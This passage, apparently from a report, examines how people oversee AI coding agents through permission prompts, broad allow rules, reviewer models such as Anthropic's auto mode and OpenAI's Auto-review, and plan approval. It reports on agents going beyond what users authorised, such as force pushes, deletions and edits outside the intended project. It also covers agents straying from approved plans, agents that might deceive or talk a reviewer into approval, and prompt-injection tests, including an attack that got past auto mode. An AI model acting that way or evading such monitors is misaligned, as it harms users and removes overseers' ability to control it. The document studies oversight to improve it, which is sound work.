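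The phone then applies the first answer to every later use, and apps use permissions often. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. Many were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection. But apps also obtained sensitive data, mostly the user's location, about 5,100 times per person per day. That is once every 17 seconds, too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time. About 75% of all requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, often because the screen was off.

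At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken when an app made a sensitive request. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. They considered about half of the unwanted requests irrelevant to what the app did. One person didn't know "why my alarm clock needs to know where I am". Blocking a request in the survey had no consequences, so people might refuse less often if doing so stopped the app from working.

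A first answer can therefore be right when the user gives it and wrong later. Someone may want a map app to know their location while they are driving but not while they are asleep. To find out how often this happens, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, prompted 131 people on their phones, up to once a day, to say whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Asking at first use would have matched people's answers 84% of the time, compared with 25% for asking at installation, but it would still have been wrong about one time in six. People's answers depended strongly on what they were doing and whether the app was visible.

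### One-time and expiring permissions

Android 11 added an "Only this time" option for location, the microphone and the camera. It suits someone who wants to share their location just once. According to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, the permission lasts while the app is on the screen and for a short time afterwards, or longer if the app keeps a visible service running. The permission prompt appears again the next time the user opens the app and it needs the data.

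The same version began to remove permissions from apps that nobody had opened for a few months. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) points out that people with dozens of apps struggle to keep track of what they have allowed. Google later extended the feature to phones running Android 6.0 and above, with exceptions for some apps that employers manage. The feature takes almost none of the user's attention, but it only removes forgotten permissions, so an app that someone opens every day keeps its access even if it misuses it.

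Android 11 also made refusals last. If someone refuses an app the same permission twice, the phone stops showing the prompt, so the app can't keep asking until the user gives in.

### Chrome's quieter prompts

Websites also ask for permissions, and people refuse or ignore many of these requests, especially those to send notifications. Chrome therefore replaces some prompts with a small, easily ignored label in the address bar.

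*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chrome decides when to show the label instead of a full prompt. If hardly anyone accepts a site's requests, Chrome shows the least noticeable version of the label. For other sites, a model on the user's computer predicts whether the person will agree, using signals such as their answers to recent prompts and whether they clicked or typed just before the request. Chrome uses this prediction only for people who have seen at least four full prompts in the past 28 days, and shows the label if the model predicts they are very unlikely to agree.

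The researchers analysed more than 20 million prompts from June 2023. The model made the choice for 43% of notification requests and quieted 96% of those. People accepted only about 1% of the quieted requests, which the researchers report as 99% precision. That figure probably overstates the model's precision, because people can't accept a request they haven't noticed. In a survey of about 13,100 users who had just received a quiet prompt, 51% hadn't noticed it. Of those asked, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request after all, and only 40% chose a useful first step for doing so. Still, 84% of those asked found the feature at least moderately helpful.

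In *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, Agarwal and Sartori (2026) have since announced a less intrusive notification prompt for Chrome on phones. According to Android Authority, the prompt disappears if the user ignores it. Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* describes a feature that removes notification permission from sites the user hasn't interacted with recently.

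This approach would be much riskier for AI agents. Someone who ignores a website's request can usually carry on reading without granting the permission, but ignoring an agent's request stalls the task. A model that predicted agent users' answers would also nearly always predict a yes, so it would save them effort by approving actions. A wrong prediction in Chrome means someone misses a notification, while a wrong prediction in an agent could let the one dangerous command run.

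### What "always allow" covers

If a user tells an agent to "always allow" something, the agent stops asking, and the user no longer reviews anything the rule matches. How much goes unreviewed depends on the rule. Allowing a command that lists the files in a folder permits little else, but if the rule covers every command that begins with "python", the agent can do nearly anything without asking.

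Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. The agent can write that code itself, in a file or in the command. The code can delete a folder, read saved passwords, send them to a website or start other programs. A rule that denies the usual deletion command wouldn't stop the code from deleting files, because the command still begins with "python". A sandbox could limit the damage, but in Codex, allow rules like this let commands run outside the sandbox.

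Anthropic published figures on how common such rules were among Claude Code users in June 2026.

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Allowed an interpreter such as Python, without allowing every command | 43% |
| Bypassed checks or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
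| Started with checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

If the second and third figures are also shares of active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allowed almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who turned off nearly all checks with people who may have stopped the prompts for one harmless command.

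Someone who has allowed Python no longer sees prompts for Python commands, so Claude Code's 97% approval rate leaves out everything people allowed in advance.

Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with no restrictions, so the first agent could have used the second to do anything it wasn't allowed to do itself. The researchers blame the frequent prompts that also push other users towards full access.

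In auto mode, Claude Code now sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any code, so the automated reviewer still checks those commands. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches to manual mode to supervise a risky job more closely could therefore reactivate an old rule that lets Python commands run without a prompt.

### Does repeated approval show a preference?

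Someone who has approved the same command a hundred times may not want it allowed for good, because they may have been approving it without much thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests because they were in a rush.

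In the survey, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times, which is a better reason to relax. An approval log doesn't distinguish them from people who have stopped reading the requests, or from the 22.4% who refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time.

Even a real preference often depends on the circumstances. In the survey, 81.3% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission with clear limits, and 67.3% were less likely to grant one that didn't fit the task. A stored rule usually records the command but not the task that made it acceptable, much as a phone stores a user's first answer but not the situation in which they gave it. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for other developers.

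Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. The researchers recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

Asking people to state their preferences in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another part of Yan's experiment with simulated errands, participants wrote standing rules before the agent started work. They set most of the rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

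### Expiry, narrow scope and permission for one task

Permissions that expire after each session can still prevent most prompts. Suppose an agent runs a project's tests 20 times in each of two sessions a day. Over 20 working days, asking every time produces 800 prompts, asking once per session produces 40, and asking only once produces one. Session permissions therefore remove 95% of the prompts and still let the user reconsider each session.

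However, expiry doesn't limit what a permission covers while it lasts. A rule that lets an agent run Python for one session allows almost anything during that session, which can run for hours. Removing unused rules, as Android removes permissions from unused apps, wouldn't help much either, because a programmer's agent may use Python every day.

A narrow permission names a particular command, folder or recipient. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one of the projects inside. It changed others too, which limiting its write access to a single folder would have prevented. In the survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer controls of this kind. But narrow rules match fewer actions, so they leave more prompts, and people wrote broad rules to avoid those interruptions. Products could make broad rules less tempting by suggesting a rule for the exact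 command on the screen instead of leaving users to write their own.

A third option is to tie the permission to a task. In the invoice example, the user could let the agent send one e-mail to the auditor as part of this month's reconciliation, after which the permission would end. This is closest to how the survey respondents said they judge requests, but it is the hardest to enforce. A program can easily count e-mails and check the recipient, but a person or another model has to judge whether an action serves the task.

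None of these limits would catch raw invoice rows in report.csv, so the user would still have to check the attachment each month. About 12 prompts a year is a small burden compared with a leak of suppliers' data, so a lasting permission makes little sense here. It makes much more sense for a test command that runs 800 times a month in a sandbox with no network access and no hard-to-replace files.

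## Letting a second model review the agent's actions

An allow rule stops the prompts, but nobody then checks the actions it covers. A second model also spares the user most prompts, but it still checks the riskier actions before they run. It doesn't tire after 50 requests, and although it makes mistakes, it caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's trial with paid testers.

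### How auto mode reviews an action

When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, tools that only read or search skipped the reviewer, as did any action covered by a narrow allow rule. Edits to files in the project folder also skipped it, because users can normally inspect and reverse them with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files). Everything else went to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

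The reviewer works in two stages. First, a model instructed to block if in doubt gives a one-word verdict. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. This saves time and money because the model reasons at length only about the few actions it has flagged.

Under its instructions, the reviewing model must judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and runs it, for example, the model has to consider what the script does. It also has to separate what the user authorised from what merely serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise making the fix.

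When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, and the second agent's work before the results go back.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" the action. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to do so, the reviewer can still tell from the user's messages that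 the user didn't ask for this. A separate scan checks the results for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on real cases of an agent going too far when it saw the explanations and results as well. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

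An agent's account of its work can also make a reviewer too suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the evidence for the violation was always on the screen. The researchers varied how the assistant described its work, from no description to a step-by-step account in which it claimed to have verified the requirements.

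The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, however detailed the account was. But they rejected 39% of the good ones without an account and 60% with a detailed one. In signal detection terms, the account made the models more inclined to reject recommendations (their criterion) but hardly changed how well they told good ones from bad (their sensitivity). The effect came mostly from three of the five models. One of Alibaba's Qwen models went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude models changed little.

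In about 60% of these false alarms, the model flagged that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated that objection and cut false alarms considerably. Even with the labels, the three susceptible models rejected more good recommendations as the account became more detailed.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half the recommendations are bad, the detailed account would be worth including only if a miss were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% were bad, which might be more realistic for an agent's actions, the same error rates would require a miss to be about 1,500 times as harmful. Restaurant recommendations are very different from shell commands, and a persuasive account might still hide an error when the evidence isn't on the screen. Even so, the experiment is a second reason to keep an agent's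 claims about its own diligence away from the reviewer.

### False alarms and misses in March 2026

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
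| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would cut false alarms from about 850 to 40. But it reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can't catch dangerous actions the first stage missed, and it releases some that the first stage caught.

The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

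In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push. The engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. Anthropic reports that the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the system. The synthetic attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17% miss rate for real overreach.

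### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, which accounted for 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's illustration. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

According to OpenAI, this reviewer is itself an agent that can run read-only checks. Unlike Anthropic's, it receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more facts but also makes it more exposed to misleading text.

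Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. The researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. Synthetic tests can cover dangers that are rare in ordinary work, but their results depend on which cases researchers invent. The 90.3% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, which caught 83% of real overreach.

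The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. People approve some dangerous actions, so the reviewer may have been right to disagree with staff on some of the other 0.9%, and it may have repeated their mistakes in some of its approvals. The 0.9% is therefore not a reliable false alarm rate.

### Did auto mode reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to answering this. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, and there was a gap at every level of severity it tested.

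However, the way the safety systems selected sessions could alone create such a gap. Suppose each mode has the same total number of sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally harmful. This could happen if the systems often flag sessions in which the reviewer blocked a dangerous action. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

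Users' choice of mode may also skew the comparison. Before Anthropic collected the data in May and June, it had advised people not to substitute auto mode for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice did their most dangerous work in manual mode, which would raise the rate of serious harm there even if both kinds of review were equally good. But agents can run for longer in auto mode, so each session offers more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

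Leaving out harm that users explicitly requested may also favour auto mode. In auto mode, a user may have to name a dangerous action before the reviewer will allow it, whereas in manual mode they can just click "yes". The same mistake might then count as requested in auto mode and unrequested in manual mode. Randomly assigning users to a mode would not fix this, though it would remove most of the other problems.

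### What independent tests found

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, and asks for more independent confirmation of its defences against prompt injection.

Anthropic had paid Trajectory Labs to test those defences with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode contributed little to Claude's result, because an average of only 0.09% succeeded even when Claude Code ran with its checks bypassed. Auto-review reduced successful attacks more, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access.

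Less than three weeks after his request, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the samples were small, with the main version of the attack succeeding in three of five runs. That is too few runs to estimate a success rate, but enough to show that a result of zero in 720 doesn't mean attacks are impossible.

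A reviewer can also allow unauthorized actions when an ordinary request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared cluster. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority as the researchers defined it. Many were edits to files in the project folder, which weren't sent to the reviewer, but the reviewer also allowed 70% of the unauthorized actions it did check. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

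*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that neither the request nor the earlier tool results had stated. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits. The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

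| Product | Forbidden actions allowed, original request | Forbidden actions allowed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the instructions, but not all of it. Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but allowed it anyway because the likely damage was small.

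Removing tool results also makes reviewers miss more forbidden actions. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. When several models took the same test with the limits stated, they missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

A stronger model didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's reviewing model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the new model refused every request for a detailed check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms in a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

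Clear instructions had the largest effect on the agents themselves. When all three products repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the researchers had taken those limits from the answer key, and real users may not think of every limit in advance.

### If the agent tries to deceive the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check. Even without a deceptive model, OpenAI's testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

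Anthropic answers part of this objection by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer. An agent that conceals its intentions can still fail the check if its action breaks a rule. If the action looks harmless, monitoring the agent's reasoning may reveal the problem, unless the agent hides its intentions there too. Both products also limit repeated attempts, though a deceptive agent may need only one approval. Codex, for example, ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

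Neither company promises that its reviewer will prevent harm. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review of sensitive operations. Willison wrote in March that he trusts a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access much more than a model's judgement.

### What is left for people

Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's March error rates, the reviewer would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. If a person then checked only the blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if they checked every action. That should greatly weaken the low-prevalence effect.

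But the two dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed would never reach that person. Someone who sees only blocked actions can correct false alarms or mistakenly release a dangerous action, but can't catch the ones the reviewer missed, however closely they pay attention. Codex limits mistaken releases by applying a user's approval of a denied action to only one retry, which the reviewer checks again and can still refuse.

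People could instead decide the cases that the reviewer is unsure about, but this works only if the reviewer is less confident when it is wrong. In the restaurant experiment, the Qwen model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Google's Gemma was noticeably less confident when it was wrong, so a company would have to test each model.

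The person may also return to a session that has been running for hours and know little about how the problem arose. In most Claude Code sessions, the reason given for a block is now just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Deciding whether to lift the block can require more investigation than answering an ordinary approval prompt.

People also shift some of their work to before the agent starts, when they set limits and decide which actions to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who switches back to manual approval to check each code review before the agent sends it on his behalf. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands outright.

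Companies then have to decide how much human checking is enough. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team that aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reversed changes. That target is practical for code because faulty code often causes visible problems. It would work less well for an agent's actions, because a data leak that nobody discovers wouldn't affect either number.

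## Approving a whole plan or each step

A user can limit an agent before it starts by approving its plan. Many programming agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project without changing it, writes out what it intends to do, and waits for the user's decision. A single approval can then replace dozens of prompts, but the user gives it before the agent has worked out the details.

### What a plan shows and what only a step shows

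In the invoice example, the plan might be to match each invoice to a payment, add up the totals for each supplier and e-mail them to the auditor. From this plan, the user can judge whether the goal is right, whether it covers the right months and whether the matching method makes sense, which is hard to do from individual prompts. Someone who approves sensible steps one at a time may never notice that a step is missing.

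But the plan can't show what is in report.csv, because the file doesn't exist yet. The exact file, recipient or amount often becomes clear only when the agent is about to act. A plan to "e-mail the totals to the auditor" can be sound even if the agent later picks the wrong contact.

A plan can also depend on a fact that nobody has checked. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review agents' plans. One described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood their request but not whether its plan would work.

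### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. This is plausible because a plan usually arrives near the start of a task, in ordinary language, while the user is still thinking about what they want. Felder and colleagues' interviews indicate that people also tend to ask for plans when the work is large or unfamiliar, so they have more reason to read them.

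However, a gap of this size could appear even if people read both with equal care, because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan bundles 16 independent decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%.

Rejecting a plan may also be a way of asking for a better one. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review plans for new features in a bookmark manager. When they used the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, the developers intervened 32 times, with 29 messages to the agent and three outright rejections. The researchers split these interventions into 54 requests. The largest group, 12, was about how the plan was presented, and 11 asked for clarification. Only seven corrected or added a software requirement. The researchers planted no dangers in the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the developers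 would have caught one. Anthropic's 39% can't show this either, because it is a rejection rate, not a measure of how often people caught dangers.

People can rubber-stamp plans too. Six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing straight through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to check the result later or be able to reverse it. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In another deployment that Felder and colleagues cite, engineers approved 82% of plans, so plan review doesn't always lead to a rejection rate near 39%.

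### Does involving people in the plan help?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested plan review and step review separately. They analysed 248 people recruited online, who worked with an AI assistant in a simulated environment on six everyday tasks, including currency exchange, paying off a credit card and planning a trip. About a quarter of the participants could edit the plan, a quarter could approve or change each step, a quarter could do both, and the rest could do neither. The assistant's original plan was flawed in three of the six tasks.

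Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. On the three tasks with sound plans, 75% to 97% of each group gave a calibrated answer. On the three with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group did, because most people trusted those plans too. Letting people edit the plan didn't significantly improve their judgement on any task, and made it worse on one.

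Involvement had mixed effects on the results. The table shows how often the assistant completed the task correctly.

| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

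In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the assistant could take only one action per step. People who reviewed only the steps couldn't add the missing transaction, so all of them failed. Those who could edit the plan could split the step, and the tutorial had taught them how, but nearly nine in ten still got the wrong result.

In the trip task, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the steps helped, but reviewing only the plan didn't. In the alarm task, the original plan needed no changes, and people who could edit it often made it worse.

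Even with a high-quality plan, 235 of 717 attempts produced the wrong result. In almost half of these, the assistant chose the right type of action but gave it a wrong input, such as a date or an account number. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. The assistant used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, so current agents should fail much less often. Wrong inputs are still a reason to check a step after approving the plan, because a wrong account number can look as valid as the right one.

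### Calculating when to check

A person could also check the work at a few points, instead of approving only the plan or every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model for choosing those points. They first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks. Participants usually checked whether the final result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct that error and waited while it redid the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

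Unlike approval prompts, Zhou and colleagues' checks come after the agent has completed one or more steps.

The model looks for the schedule that takes the least time on average. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If every step has the same costs, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*d* × (*m* − *i*) + *f* + *r* × (*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

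where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

The first term, *c*, is the time the check takes. The second term covers the case where all the steps since the last check are right. *P* is the probability of this case, the product of those steps' success probabilities. *V*(*j*) is the expected time still needed from step *j* if the user chooses the best later checks.

The sum covers the cases in which something went wrong. *Q*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* was the first error. The user then inspects each step up to *m*, which takes *d* per step, and spends *f* explaining the correction. The agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, which takes *r* per step. The sum also includes *V*(*m* − 1), the expected time needed from the last correct step, because the agent can get the repeated steps wrong again. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the next check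 that gives the smallest *T* at each point.

Zhou and colleagues give a five-step example with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. They leave out *f* because the user has to explain every correction no matter when the check happens.

Suppose the user has verified step 3 and must decide whether to check after step 4 or wait until the end. If they had verified step 4, only step 5 would remain. The final check takes 1 unit of effort, and there is a 15% chance of an error, which takes 1 unit to diagnose and 1 to redo the step before the user is back at the same point. The expected effort remaining after verifying step 4 is therefore *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), or about 1.53.

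If the user waits until the end, the check again costs 1. There is a 72.25% chance that both steps are right and the task is finished. There is a 15% chance that step 4 is wrong, which costs 1 to diagnose and 2 to redo, and returns the user to step 3. The remaining 12.75% is the chance that step 4 is right but step 5 is wrong. That costs 2 to diagnose and 1 to redo, and returns the user to step 4. Therefore

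*T*(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + *V*(3)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53).

Waiting is the better choice, so *V*(3) equals *T*(3, 5), and solving the equation gives about 2.4 units. Checking after step 4 as well would take about 3.0 units.

In the paper's schedule, someone who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2 and 3 and at the end, so the checks are closer together near the less reliable early steps. The printed equation doesn't quite reproduce this schedule. From step 2, it favours waiting until the end (about 3.2 units) over checking after step 3 (about 3.7). The example is therefore more useful for understanding the method than for deciding exactly where to place these checks.

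### What the checks saved, and what the model leaves out

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

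Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use. The model also assumes that attention doesn't fall as the number of checks grows, and that checking finds the error. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, even though they were looking for one.

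The more serious limitation for dangerous actions is that the model accounts for time but not harm. In one simulation of a 16-step task, it recommended only one check, at the end, once each step was 99% reliable. That may be sensible for filling a shopping basket, but a final check comes too late if step 9 emails customer data to a stranger, because the agent can't undo that step. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors besides time to the model and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

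Counting harm justifies more checks only if people pay attention to them. Suppose a step has a 1% chance of leaking data, a leak would take ten hours to deal with, and checking the step takes ten seconds. A perfect check would save six minutes on average. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's trial, it would save about 49 seconds, and at the 5% rate after 50 or more prompts, 18 seconds. If the risk of a leak were only one in 1,000, a check at the 5% rate would save less than two seconds, which is less than the ten seconds it takes.

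### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced developers seem to put much more effort into planning and reviewing than into watching the agent work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers drafted plans with their agents, split large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the key piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most of the tasks they delegated were small and finished quickly, so they could wait for the result.

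Reviewing the result could be tedious. When developers asked for a fix, the agent might change other parts of the code too, so they felt they had to review everything again. Some instead treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said "I just look at the plan" and didn't care what happened in between.

That shortcut works only if agents follow their plans. Felder and colleagues checked this by having agents carry out the plans that their 16 developers had accepted. With the ordinary plan modes, developers had added 18 requirements that the researchers could assess, and the agents followed 11. Six of the seven failures involved planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Passing the researchers' tests of the requested features didn't show that an agent had followed its plan, because all the finished programs passed, including one whose agent had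 skipped the planned web and mobile changes.

The agents followed 31 of 33 such requirements when developers used Waypoint, the researchers' own tool. It marks the assumptions in a plan, lets people comment on particular parts and attaches checks to each stage. The two sets of requirements differed, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and about eight without it. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, but they didn't do significantly better on a short comprehension quiz. A better-organised plan may therefore make people more confident in it without improving their understanding.

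Users also complain about agents that depart from plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. In 11.5% of the 6,623 failures it found, the agent departed from an approved plan or the expected course of the work. In another 4.2%, the agent took a consequential action without asking, while in only 1.2% it asked unnecessarily.

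These percentages don't show how common each failure is, because people choose what to post. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how many of them had encountered a failure and how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants rated unnecessary questions a minor problem, 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, and considered failing to ask both more serious and harder to notice. But they judged failures from short scenarios, which wouldn't capture how a hundred unnecessary questions affect how carefully someone reads the next one.

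### When an agent should ask again

If every step of an approved plan needs its own approval, approving the plan saves no effort. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a new tool call within the scope of the user's decision should need no further approval, while any expansion of that scope should be a separate request. It also suggests approving work in stages, with the agent first exploring under limited access and then proposing a plan based on what it learns. This could reveal some obstacles before the user commits to a plan.

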